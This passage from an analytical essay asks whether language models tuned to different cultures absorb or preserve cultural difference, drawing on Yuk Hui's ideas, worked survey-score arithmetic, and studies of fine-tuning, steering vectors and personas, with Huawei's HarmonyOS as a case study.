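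Country settings also fit the word "contingency" imperfectly. A contingency is unforeseen, but the developers drew up the list of 14 or 18 countries themselves. A country setting resembles the result of absorption, after people have turned an unforeseen difference into a parameter. Memory features match Hui's description better, because they let the assistant use details that no one at OpenAI planned for, such as a strict grandmother who lives upstairs.

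## What would show that difference is absorbed, and what would show that it is preserved?

One objection to applying Hui's argument to steered models is that no evidence could prove it wrong. If an assistant gives every parent the same American advice, a critic can say that it erases Danish and Indian ways of raising children. If the developers then add a Danish and an Indian setting, the same critic can say that the system has absorbed both. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made this kind of complaint about the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child, because both might be overcoming feelings of inferiority. Popper thought this was a weakness, since no behavior could ever count against the theory.

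It can be reasonable to make two opposite complaints about the same thing. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, reviews how researchers judge variety in the output of language models and describes two failures of representation. In erasure, a model defaults to the majority whenever the prompt is unspecific, so a smaller group hardly ever appears. In stereotyping, the group appears, but only in a few fixed roles. A developer could in principle avoid both with a model that includes the group and shows how much its members vary. The claim that difference is absorbed likewise needs some possible result that its defenders would accept as evidence against it.

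Hui's use of "absorb" doesn't supply a test for telling absorbed difference from preserved difference. He told Lovink that a living organism can "absorb contingency" and make it valuable, and that today's machine learning can do so too. If organisms do this, absorbing can't be a fault in itself, so the complaint that models absorb difference has to be about something narrower. A system absorbs a difference when it can represent and use that difference while its own ends stay the same. A difference is preserved when the people who hold it can still develop it by their own standards and can change or refuse the system. A model with a Danish setting could fit either definition, so one has to look at how the model works and whether Danes can change or refuse it.

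### Five tests

The five tests in the table were devised for this report and do not come from Hui. They specify in advance which results would support each side, so that neither side can reinterpret an experiment after seeing the results.

| Test | Favours absorption | Favours preservation | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do differences between and within cultures survive? | Cultures converge, or all simulated members of a culture agree | Both differences stay close to their size among people, even on questions the developers did not tune for | The average match with survey answers rises |
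| 2. Does steering change reasons and concepts? | Only conclusions or style change | New reasons appear, affect new cases, and convince members that they are well supported | The model adds local words or a fluent explanation |
| 3. Can a community add a question or refuse one? | It can only supply answers to other people's questions | Its question enters the evaluation, or its refusal holds | Developers consult it, and nobody can tell what changed |
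| 4. Can difference change the system's objective? | Only data and settings change | Developers adopt the community's aim although the old score falls | The old and new aims favour the same model |
| 5. Can the community leave and carry on its practice? | The practice fails without the system | The practice continues by the community's own standards | Nobody has tried to leave, or members switch to a similar system |

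A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. It might describe Danes very well and still give them no say in anything. A model that describes them crudely might do no harm to people who can easily ignore it.

### Do the differences survive?

Suppose a survey question offers three answers, and the members of culture X choose A, B and C at 60, 30 and 10 percent. One model of X always answers A. If we compare it with a randomly chosen member, it matches 60 percent of the time. A second model gives each answer as often as the members do. It matches when both say A, both say B or both say C:

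0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

The first model ignores 40 percent of the culture and still scores 14 points higher than the accurate one. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the members' shares and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the model's, the expected match is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃

This sum rises whenever the model shifts some of its answers from a less popular option to the most popular one, so a model scores highest by giving the majority answer every time. Developers who train for this score therefore reward flattening, whether or not they intend to.

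Another score can reverse the ranking. This score adds up the gaps between the model's share and the members' share for each of the three answers, then halves the total. The model that always says A is 0.4 away from culture X, while the one that reproduces the spread is at 0. Readers of cultural alignment studies should therefore check what a score rewards before interpreting its value.

Now let the members of culture Y choose A, B and C at 30, 60 and 10 percent. A random member of X and a random member of Y agree with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, so they disagree 63 percent of the time. Two random members of X already disagree 54 percent of the time, and so do two members of Y. Crossing from one culture to the other adds only nine points of disagreement. Models can change this picture in several ways:

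| Who answers | Disagreement within X | Disagreement between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| People, or models that reproduce their spread | 54% | 63% |
| Models that always give their culture's majority answer | 0% | 100% |
| One model that answers A for both cultures | 0% | 0% |
| Models that pick an answer at random | 67% | 67% |

The majority model for X always answers A, and the one for Y always answers B. Someone who consulted both would conclude that the two cultures have nothing in common on this question, although 37 of every 100 random pairs across the two cultures agree. The models exaggerate the difference between the cultures while removing all variation within each. A researcher who measured only how far apart the simulated countries are could mistake this for success.

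The single model in the third row makes the cultures identical, and the fine-tuned models of Zhang and colleagues moved some way in that direction. The random models show why variety should not be treated as good in itself. They differ from one another more than people do, both within and between cultures, but contain no information about either culture.

A model can also match a culture's results on each question separately but lose how the answers combine. Suppose half the members of a culture answer yes to two yes-or-no questions and the other half answer no to both. A model that tosses a fair coin for each question reproduces the even split on both, but half of its simulated members say yes to one question and no to the other, which no real member does. The first test should therefore compare patterns of answers across questions as well as the share for each answer.

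### Why a perfect match would not satisfy Hui

Hui would have grounds to object even to a model that got every share and every pattern right, though such a model would be a real achievement and might be very useful to a researcher or a traveller.

Each culture's answers to the question above are three percentages that add up to 100, so one can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent everyone choosing A, B or C. X and Y are different points in the same triangle, as is any other culture that answers the question. The triangle cannot represent people who think the question makes no sense. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) describes globalization so far as a largely one-sided process that used technical and economic means to make one region's worldview universal. A shared questionnaire need not do that, but it can contribute if people from one region write the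 questions and everyone else answers them.

For Hui, difference also requires more than distance. He expects new thought to come from incompatibility between traditions, but he told Lovink that neither tradition must dominate the other. Two points in a triangle may be far apart, but they are never incompatible in this sense because both are measured on the same scale.

According to Afterall's *On the Persistence of the Non Modern*, Hui wants people to engage with non-modern knowledge and conceive a future for it. A survey, however, records what people answered in a particular year. If a model still reproduces those answers perfectly a decade later, it is an accurate record of them, but the people may have changed their minds since then for reasons the survey didn't cover.

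This standard is so severe that censuses, dictionaries and most of social science would also fail it, because they put people into shared categories, even though doing so often helps those people. The first test is therefore best treated as a minimum. A model that fails it has lost something that people in the culture would recognize, but it may pass and still have absorbed the culture very well.

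### Do the reasons change, or only the answers?

Two parents may give the same survey answer, that a child should learn to follow rules, for different reasons. One may think rules help children do well at school, while the other thinks children owe obedience to their elders, whatever it does for their marks.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained the problem with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One boy's eyelid twitches, and another boy winks at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but only the wink is a message, and you have to know something about the boys and their customs to tell them apart. Geertz also took from Ryle the term "thick description" for an account that includes what an act means to the people involved, as opposed to a thin description, which records only the movement.

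Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply this to language models. They want models to produce "thick outputs", answers that are factually correct and also carry cultural meaning, such as respect for an older person shown through the degree of formality. They set three necessary conditions: the model must represent a cultural context narrow enough to handle, it must be able to produce answers with layers of meaning, and each answer must fit the context and intention behind the user's prompt. They argue that cultural alignment therefore exists only in particular exchanges, not in a model as a whole, because whether an answer is culturally meaningful depends on the user. A score of 90 percent on questions about a culture doesn't show whether the model has understood it.

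Orlowski and colleagues' argument supports looking past conclusions, but it includes no experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how often current models fail. A thick understanding of culture also doesn't prevent absorption, since a salesman who can tell a wink from a twitch will probably sell more. Orlowski and colleagues recommend dividing culture into specific contexts with "clearly defined parameters", which makes the task manageable but also brings back variables that somebody has fixed in advance.

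People who disagree about a conclusion have trouble judging the reasons for it fairly. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, suggest borrowing a habit from literary scholars, who can reject an interpretation and still recognize that it has good support. Their example comes from "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city in the Bible. One reading connects the comparison with her failing health and approaching death. Another stresses the comedy of a practical woman inspecting heaven as she inspects Copenhagen. Both readings can draw on details in the story, and both can be right, though a third might contradict the text.

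Hershcovich and colleagues therefore propose three separate judgments. Evaluators first look for plain errors, such as invented evidence. They then rate how well the evidence supports the reading, and finally how plausible they themselves find it. For the parenting question, this would mean asking Danish parents whether people around them might make and defend a model's argument, as well as whether they agree with it themselves. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that it still has to be tested whether evaluators can reliably keep these judgments apart.

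Hershcovich and colleagues point out that the reasons a model writes can differ from the computation behind its answer, so even a convincing explanation may reveal little about how the model reached that answer. One way to check is to change a fact that matters to one possible reason but not to another. Suppose a model advises a parent to insist on a quiet hour after school, because the grandmother upstairs expects it and the child should respect her wishes. The researcher then adds that the grandmother has moved to another city. If the advice depended on respect for her, it should change, or the model should explain why her wishes still matter. If the model gives the same advice but now justifies it by citing homework, respect for the grandmother probably wasn't the basis for the original advice.

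A model can also change its reasons too easily. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that it may learn to give up a well-supported reading whenever someone challenges it, and they want tests that distinguish a good reason to revise from pressure to agree. If a steered model defends obedience to elders but drops the idea at the user's first objection, it has adopted only a manner of speaking. It has learned a stereotype if it brings up obedience whenever a prompt mentions India.

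Local vocabulary is weak evidence in either direction. In *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics* (e-flux), Hui explains that Japanese scholars translated many Western terms into Chinese characters, and that China then adopted these translations, including the word for metaphysics. A model could therefore answer in perfect Chinese and still be using a European concept. But Chinese speakers have had more than a century to make such words their own, so a concept's imported origin doesn't make it foreign to them. The second test depends on what the model can do with the concept in a new case.

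### Who chooses the questions?

Some parents might reject the choice between rules and independence because they think children learn to think for themselves by first mastering rules. If a model must return the number of one option, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, its answer cannot express this view. The third test is whether such parents can change that. They might add a question about the order in which children should learn the two things and have developers evaluate the model on it. Or they might refuse the original question, so that the model reports their objection to users instead of assigning the parents an answer.

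According to Orlowski and colleagues, when nobody takes responsibility for the questions, developers gather large amounts of "cultural data" without saying what they want the model to align with, and the model's own patterns end up defining what counts as aligned. Hershcovich and colleagues come closer to a working alternative, in which experts can challenge the criteria of an evaluation as well as the model's answers. They also warn that translating a question or rating term can change what it measures. They would adapt the criteria locally and, where evaluative traditions differ, keep separate profiles instead of combining everything into one score.

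The challengers in their scheme are literary scholars, though, and they concede that professional conventions can exclude some voices. Any version of this test raises the problem of who speaks for a community. A government that wants a chatbot to follow its political line could also present that demand as a culture refusing a foreign question. A refusal is better evidence that difference is preserved if the community's members can see, dispute and reverse it.

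### Can a community change what the system is for?

New data change a model's weights but not the rule that scores it. Training looks for the weights θ that maximize J(θ, d), where d is the data from the cultures and J is the scoring rule. Correcting survey answers changes d, but the fourth test is whether a community can change J.

One might notice such a change using the earlier numbers. Suppose the developers score their model by how often it matches a random member of X, and the members complain that it hides their minorities. If the developers start comparing whole distributions instead, the best model becomes the one that reproduces the spread, even though this lowers the old score from 60 to 46. Developers who cared only about the old score would have no reason to accept this loss, so if they accept it, that is fairly good evidence that their aim has changed.

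Whether a result shows that difference was absorbed or preserved depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A company might accept the lower match because customers in X like the new version and pay for it. The scoring rule has then changed, but the company's commercial goal has not. It is correct to say both that X has changed the model and that the company has absorbed X's complaint. A critic has to name the system before running the test, because moving from the smaller system to the larger one whenever a result looks unfavourable would again make the argument impossible to refute.

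Not every objective should be open to every community. Dhingra discusses a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Answers should agree about medical facts and dangerous doses, but they should offer a range of treatments. A community could reasonably ask that the range include treatments its members value, and the developers could reasonably agree but still refuse to change the safe dose of a drug.

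### Can people leave?

Suppose teachers use an assistant to write stories for their pupils in a small language, and the provider then withdraws it. If the teachers can still write good stories, or know people who can, the practice never depended on the system. If nobody remembers how, or if everyone now judges a story by whether it resembles the assistant's, the practice has become part of something the teachers do not control. Whether repeated use weakens such skills is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the first year and the tenth.

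The option to leave can matter even if nobody uses it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organization may listen to complaints more carefully if the people complaining can leave. He also saw that leaving can weaken protest, since the most demanding members are often the first to go. For a community with a credible alternative, the fifth test could affect the third and fourth, because a developer has more reason to accept the community's questions or change an objective if it might otherwise lose the community.

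Switching from one assistant to another is weaker evidence that difference is preserved, because the second may ask the same questions and pursue the same objective under a different name.

### Has Huawei built another Android?

In 2019, Hui asked whether Huawei would build a system that was really its own or, as the unedited text of his interview with Lovink has it, "only another Android coded in Chinese language". Seven years later, the answer shows how the last three tests work and how their results can differ. Here Huawei takes the place of the community, and Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the system it might leave.

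Huawei had started work on HarmonyOS before Hui asked his question. Jamestown Foundation's *HarmonyOS NEXT* traces the effort to 2012, when Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, pointed to the risk of relying on foreign operating systems. Caixin Global's *Success of Huawei’s HarmonyOS Will Depend on Soft Skills* (2019) reported on the announcement of HarmonyOS in August 2019, a few weeks before the interview appeared, and described the odds as heavily against it. For a while, the less flattering half of Hui's question seemed to describe the result. Abuya (2021) stated his view in the headline *Huawei’s HarmonyOS Preview is Out, But it is Just Another Android Fork*. A fork is a copy of a program's code that a different group then develops.

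HarmonyOS 5, released in October 2024, could no longer run Android apps, according to TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS had 19 percent of China's smartphone market, ahead of Apple's iOS with 17 percent. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reported in late November that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers ran version 5 or later. Xinhua is China's state news agency and presents this as a national success, but TechNode had reported a similar independent estimate a week earlier.

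On the fifth test, Huawei has left Android and carried on its business, but in 2024, at least, its new kernel, the core program of its operating system, still relied on work by Linux programmers. Xinhua reports that Huawei developed the system without the Linux kernel, on which Android runs, and without Android's open-source code. In *Microkernel Goes General*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe Huawei's kernel. Unlike Linux, it keeps only a few functions in its core and runs the rest as separate services, so that a fault in one is less likely to damage the others. Yet they made it fully compatible with Linux programs and built a container that can run unmodified Linux drivers, the software that operates parts such as cameras and screens. Phones and vehicles needed more than 700 drivers, and Chen and colleagues estimated that rewriting them would take over 5,000 person-years.

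Huawei also does well on the third test. A company that adapts Android works with the functions Google has designed, whereas Huawei now has its own kernel and programming language and can decide which functions its phones offer to apps. It is less clear what HarmonyOS lets other people decide. Xinhua reports more than 14,000 contributors to OpenHarmony, the open-source version, and over 120 customized versions for sectors such as power, water management and manufacturing. These figures show that industries can adapt the system to their needs, but not whether a cultural community has added a requirement of its own or refused one of Huawei's.

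The fourth test gives a less favourable result. Chen and colleagues judge their kernel by security, reliability and speed. On smartphones, apps start 17 percent faster than on the Linux counterpart, and the screen drops 10 percent fewer frames. Xinhua measures success by the number of devices, apps and registered developers, and lists shopping, office work, travel and games among the uses. Lawfare describes an assistant, Celia, that uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and is meant to help phones, cars and other devices work together seamlessly. Google and Apple could adopt nearly all of these goals without changing direction. Independence from American suppliers is a new aim, and Hui called the outcome decisive for "a new geopolitics". But Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking* describes the diversity he hopes for as going beyond "the mere proliferation of technological gadgets and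 systems".

Shared goals don't prove that Android's goals have absorbed Huawei's, because Chinese users may want a fast phone for the same reasons as everyone else, without anyone imposing that wish on them. But the case shows that a separate system can pass the test of leaving and still do much the same things as the one it left. A country that trains its own language model from scratch and judges it by the same benchmarks as ChatGPT could end up in a similar position.

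Few communities could follow Huawei even that far. The company spent 121.38 billion yuan, about 18 billion dollars, on all its research and development in the first half of 2026. For people outside China, its success may only mean another foreign supplier. When HarmonyOS was about to reach phones, the United States Institute of Peace noted that most mobile subscribers in Africa used Google's Android on Chinese-brand phones. It described a coming contest between American and Chinese companies over what millions of Africans could see, hear, read and say. An African user who moved from Android to HarmonyOS would change suppliers without gaining any influence over either system.

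## What happens to differences between and within cultures when a model is tuned to them?

The clearest evidence of flattening comes from six models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on survey answers. They tested each model on 80 other respondents from each of 14 countries, and every model showed both a closer match and a loss of variation.

Both results depend on one measure of how similar two answers are. For a question with n ordered options, the similarity of answers y₁ and y₂ is

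S = 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (n − 1)

Two neighbouring answers on a four-point scale therefore score 0.67. For unordered options, S is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answer and the real respondent's. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between the answers a model gives for personas from different countries. Zhang and colleagues multiply both by 100.

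Alignment rose by between 1.7 points (Gemma-2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). The other measures moved as follows, with ranges covering all six models and both training sets:

| Measure | Surveyed people | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity across countries | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Share of answers that are the most common human answer | 50.0% | 38.5–41.6% | 45.8–57.7% |
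| Number of different options used | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |

The figure of 37.9 for people reflects disagreement within countries as well as between them, so a very low score implies that both kinds of disagreement have shrunk. If personas from two countries give the same answer to a question 95 percent of the time, personas within each country must agree at least 90 percent of the time.

Leaving the American and Australian respondents out of the training data did not help. Diversity fell even further in four of the six models, and in Gemma-2 it fell to 0.5, so changing a persona's country almost never changed the answer. The flattening therefore doesn't come from the American and Australian answers in the survey data.

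Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning pulls the models toward the majority answer. Nine of the twelve tuned versions give the most common answer more often than people do, but three don't, and the results for one question don't fit the conclusion well. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents chose "trust somewhat" and only 26.9 percent chose "do not trust very much", yet nearly all the tuned models gave the second answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a safe middle position, close to most other answers. But by their own measure, always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on this question, at about 0.79 compared with 0.74. Part of the reason may be that they picked the respondents in the training sample to give varied answers, so the sample's most common answer may differ from the population's.

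### Why do the answers converge?

Zhang and colleagues propose a cause inside the network. A model could in principle represent 14 countries along 14 independent directions in its activations, but training tends to favour low-rank solutions, which use few directions, and countries that share a direction are hard to keep apart. To look for this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons (single units within a layer) in each layer for every question, before and after tuning. In most cases, fewer than a tenth of the original neurons were still in the set after tuning, and for most models the number of new neurons was less than half the size of the original set.

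The paper presents this analysis as an interpretation of the result, not a rigorous causal test. That caution is justified because a model that gives everyone the same answer would probably reuse the same neurons whatever caused the sameness. A causal test would have to give the model more directions to use and check whether the differences came back.

A simpler explanation is that much of the collapse comes from how researchers score and read answers. Zhang and colleagues read answers greedily, always taking the option with the highest score. Suppose a model has learned exactly that people in one culture choose A, B and C at 60, 30 and 10 percent, and people in another at 50, 40 and 10. Under greedy reading, it answers A for everyone in both cultures. The differences are still in the model's probabilities, but the experiment would not record them. This can't explain all of the collapse,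 because the untuned models varied more under the same reading, and a model with accurate probabilities would not have given a minority answer to the question about foreigners.

Fine-tuning on survey answers does not in itself reward the majority answer. It uses the same penalty as ordinary training, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the respondent's answer. For the first culture, a model that assigns 60, 30 and 10 percent has an average penalty of 0.90, while one that exaggerates the majority by assigning 90, 5 and 5 percent has an average penalty of 1.26.

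Some other training methods do reward the majority answer. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested 16 models and variants on six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. For one variant, Ziaei tried to teach a model this spread by rewarding each answer in proportion to how many people in the country had given it. But a model maximizes this reward, like a simple match score, by always giving the most popular answer. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

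Ziaei's most accurate model matched 57.9 percent of individual answers and kept half of the human spread. It was trained with direct preference optimization, which shows a model two answers and makes one more probable relative to the other. Greedy reading did not cause the loss of spread in this case. When Ziaei sampled answers from the model's probabilities instead, only 3.7 percent changed, and the spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

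Much of the loss occurs before the model is steered toward any culture. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ziaei started from had more spread than people do, at 1.22. The first stage of turning it into a general assistant cut this to 0.59 and improved accuracy by less than a point. The original model had no gap between the study's five Western countries and the other seven, but after this stage the Western countries kept 0.81 of their spread and the others kept 0.43. Tuning on the survey widened the gap, and in the most accurate model Britain kept 0.87 of its spread and Nigeria 0.11.

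Part of the reason is that a short description of a person can't determine every answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guesses from these descriptions would keep about 0.31 of the spread on average. The model's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that, so the model failed to reflect differences that the descriptions did contain.

Whether uniform answers are a problem depends on what a model is for. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the most accurate model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents, while the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. A researcher who wants to know what people in Kenya think loses important information, but someone who asks the model for advice is better off with the uniform answer.

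None of these explanations requires recursion in Hui's sense. Researchers collected the answers once, trained the model on them, and did not feed its output back into its training. A system that grows by taking in the unexpected should also become more responsive to it, but a model that gives everyone the same answer has become less responsive. The collapse is fairly ordinary erasure, and it is just as troubling without Hui's argument.

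*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Hui describes. The model builds an internal representation of a cultural identity, writes an answer, estimates which identity the answer expresses, and revises it if the two identities don't match. Its training also draws texts from the same culture together in the model's internal space and pushes texts from different cultures apart. This could preserve differences between cultures while reducing those within them. Shen and colleagues illustrate *CALM*'s purpose with an assistant that upsets a user from Varanasi, a city sacred to Hindus, by recommending beef. Many Muslims also live in Varanasi, and a loop that corrects answers toward the city's expected identity could serve them worse. Shen and colleagues report better results on cross-cultural benchmarks, but we can't tell from these gains alone how much variation within a culture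 survives.

### Fine-tuning that keeps the spread

The strongest evidence that tuning does not always flatten differences comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters on individual answers from the World Values Survey and two American surveys. They used the probability that each model gave to every option, rather than a single answer per prompt.

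Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same question coincide:

C(q) = q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

The ratio is the model's C divided by the corresponding figure for people in the same demographic group. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as the group, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices as the group. Before tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 2.0 and 2.9 on the World Values Survey. Once the training data exceeded roughly 3,000 answers, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10 percent of the human level. With the most training data, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02.

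Skobelev and colleagues also prove why this should happen. If p is the group's distribution of answers and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q) is the amount by which the model's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. In the earlier example, the exaggerating model had a penalty of 1.26, and the lowest possible was 0.90. The excess is 0.36, and its square root is 0.60. Two of the model's answers match with a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.46 for people's answers. The gap between these probabilities is also 0.36, which is within the limit. As training brings the excess penalty toward zero, the gap in variety has to disappear too.

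A model could have the right amount of variety and still favour the wrong answers, so Skobelev and colleagues also compared the share each answer received. The median gap between a model's shares and a group's (half the sum of the absolute differences) fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. They did not measure differences between cultures directly, but these gaps limit how much such differences can shrink. If two groups differ by 0.30 and the model is off by 0.06 for each, the modelled groups must still differ by at least 0.18. If it is off by 0.11 for each, the minimum falls to 0.08.

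Zhang and colleagues trained on about 24,000 answers, far more than 3,000, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why their models flattened. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is that one read single answers and the other read full probabilities. Anyone with access to Zhang and colleagues' tuned models could check whether this explains the flattening by recording the probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues' result also weakens the low-rank explanation somewhat, because the spread recovered even though they used LoRA, which restricts the changes to a model's weights to a small number of directions. It doesn't refute the explanation, which concerns directions in the activations.

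These results do not show that the problem is solved. Training on small amounts of data can make it worse. One model's ratio started at the human level on an American survey, rose to 2.2 early in training, and then recovered. The medians cover thousands of combinations of question and group, so results for a small country could be poor without changing them. The strictest check used new respondents but not new questions, so a model might still flatten a culture on subjects the survey didn't cover. Many cultures also lack thousands of survey answers to train on.

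Other work suggests that accuracy and variety need not conflict. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) compared 18 systems in which a single model plays agents from several cultures, and found only a weak correlation between alignment and diversity (r = −0.12). Even Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation among their tuned models, although each model lost variety as they trained it.

According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have tried to train for a whole distribution of values. The paper does so with the recorded distribution for each question. It also describes an earlier method that combines the answers of several "community" models, each representing part of a population, using preset weights for how much each community counts. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives members of a culture a more direct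 role. It asks them what values they think their community holds and estimates a distribution from their replies. This can capture a norm that most people recognize but many privately reject, which a survey of personal opinions would miss.

### What does a steering vector move?

Dang and colleagues show that steering vectors can bring a model closer to a country's position on the map of values. They steered three small models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam and tested them on 300 dilemmas not used to build the vectors. Combining a vector with the detailed persona prompt brought all three models closer to the four countries, on average, than either method did alone. The improvement was statistically significant for every model-country pair except Gemma and Denmark.

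For every unit of intended movement, the models also moved between 0.72 and 0.81 units along the map's other axis, which was unwanted. Adding a persona prompt lowered this to 0.53 in Llama, but only to about 0.73 in Gemma and Qwen. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are correlated among real countries too, at r = 0.47. But if the units on both axes are comparable, that correlation would predict only about 0.47 units of unwanted movement, so the two sets of values seem to be more tightly linked in the models than among real countries. This matters most for countries with an unusual combination of values. Much of Latin America, for example, is traditional about religion and fairly high on self-expression, and steering a model toward one of these values tends to move it away from the other.

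Steering also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge and reasoning, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8 to 53.0 percent under the most intensive form of steering. Qwen lost 3 points and Llama about 2. Gemma also responded most strongly to steering, so a developer might have to accept lower accuracy on other tasks to make it more Danish.

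These results concern only differences between countries. Each country's target is a single point, so a model could match Denmark's even if all the Danes it simulated thought alike.

### Saudi and American personas

A model can also preserve the size of a cultural difference while changing what the difference consists of. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found this in JEV, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Asseri and Asseri gave the model 24 questions about work and life, first with no persona and then as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched by age and sex, in English and Arabic.

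With no persona, JEV's answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi personas. On a line from the American personas (0) to the Saudi ones (1), the default stood at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so asking in Arabic did not make it Saudi. This does not make the default American, because it also lay well off the line. In English, it was about 61 points from the average American persona, and the whole line is only about 100 points long.

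Asseri and Asseri then compared the gap between JEV's Saudi and American personas with the gap in published national scores by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, on six dimensions such as individualism and deference to power. If d is the model's set of six differences and h is Hofstede's, they ask how far d goes in the direction of h, and how far d ends up from h overall:

share = (d · h) / |h|²

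discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

In English the share was 87 percent, but the discrepancy was 62 percent, where a model that made no distinction between Saudis and Americans would score 100. Most of the error was in other directions. The model fell 13 percent short along Hofstede's direction and was off by 61 percent at right angles to it, and √(0.13² + 0.61²) is about 0.62. In Arabic the share was 62 percent and the discrepancy was 60 percent.

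Much of the deviation comes from two dimensions, long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede's scores put Saudi Arabia 10 points above the United States on long-term orientation, but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones, partly because they expressed more national pride and cared more about doing a friend a service. They also scored 43 points lower on indulgence, compared with a 16-point gap in Hofstede's scores. JEV's Saudis resemble a familiar image of a proud, strict and hospitable people. Hofstede's scores are an imperfect standard, since they come from unmatched samples and different years, and Asseri and Asseri use them only as a benchmark. Still, any measure that records only how far apart two cultures are will count both exaggerated and reversed differences as difference.

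Nationality mattered less when personas included more detail. In English, the share was 96 percent for personas with only a country and 85 percent for personas that also had an age and a sex. Age shifted the answers about as much as nationality did.

### Playing a member or predicting one

The results so far come mostly from small models or from models told to adopt a persona. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B. The makers of all four have since released newer models. The researchers asked each model 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of language and country. In separate prompts, they told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as if it came from there itself, or asked it how someone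 from there would answer.

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey results started at about 0.34. It fell by 0.073, or about a fifth, when the model forecast the results, by 0.031 when it answered as a member of the culture, and by 0.007 when the prompt only said where the user was from. Claude's distance fell by 0.018 or 0.019 with each of the three prompts. Gemini had the largest gain, 0.075, but gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the forecasting questions.

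GPT-5.4 and Gemini can therefore use more information about a country than their personas show, so a poor imitation of Jordanians doesn't prove that a model has learned little about Jordan. But the information is uneven. All four models did best on religion and worse on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. They also improved less for Britain, Canada and the United States than for countries such as Egypt and India, whose survey answers are further from the models' defaults. The models seem to handle large, well-known contrasts better than small ones.

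Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one answer for each combination of model, prompt, question and country, and compared it with the full range of human answers. When people disagree, no single answer can match them all, so part of the remaining distance between the model's answer and theirs is unavoidable. A single answer also can't show variation, so the experiment can't show whether these models preserve differences within a country.

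To study differences within groups, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, profiles of 1,000 survey respondents that listed attributes such as age, education and occupation. The profiles improved the match with people's answers in five models. In those five, however, between 55 and 83 percent of the simulated respondents were closer to the middle of their group than the real respondents were, which the paper calls stereotyping. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 81 percent, compared with about 50 percent when one real member of a group stands in for another. A careful human forecaster who knew only someone's age, education and job would also guess near the middle of the group, so the result doesn't require any special prejudice. It becomes a problem when an assistant treats the guess as what the person actually thinks.

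### Which of the five tests do these studies reach?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first test, whether differences survive. Small models fail it badly when researchers read only their top answer, and Ziaei's most accurate model fails it even when the software samples from its probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues' models come close to passing for differences within groups, at least on questions in their training data. For the most capable models, the evidence covers prompting but not fine-tuning.

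Dang and colleagues' dilemmas are relevant to the second test, about reasons, because they show that a steered preference can carry over to new cases. But their models only choose between two options and give no reasons.

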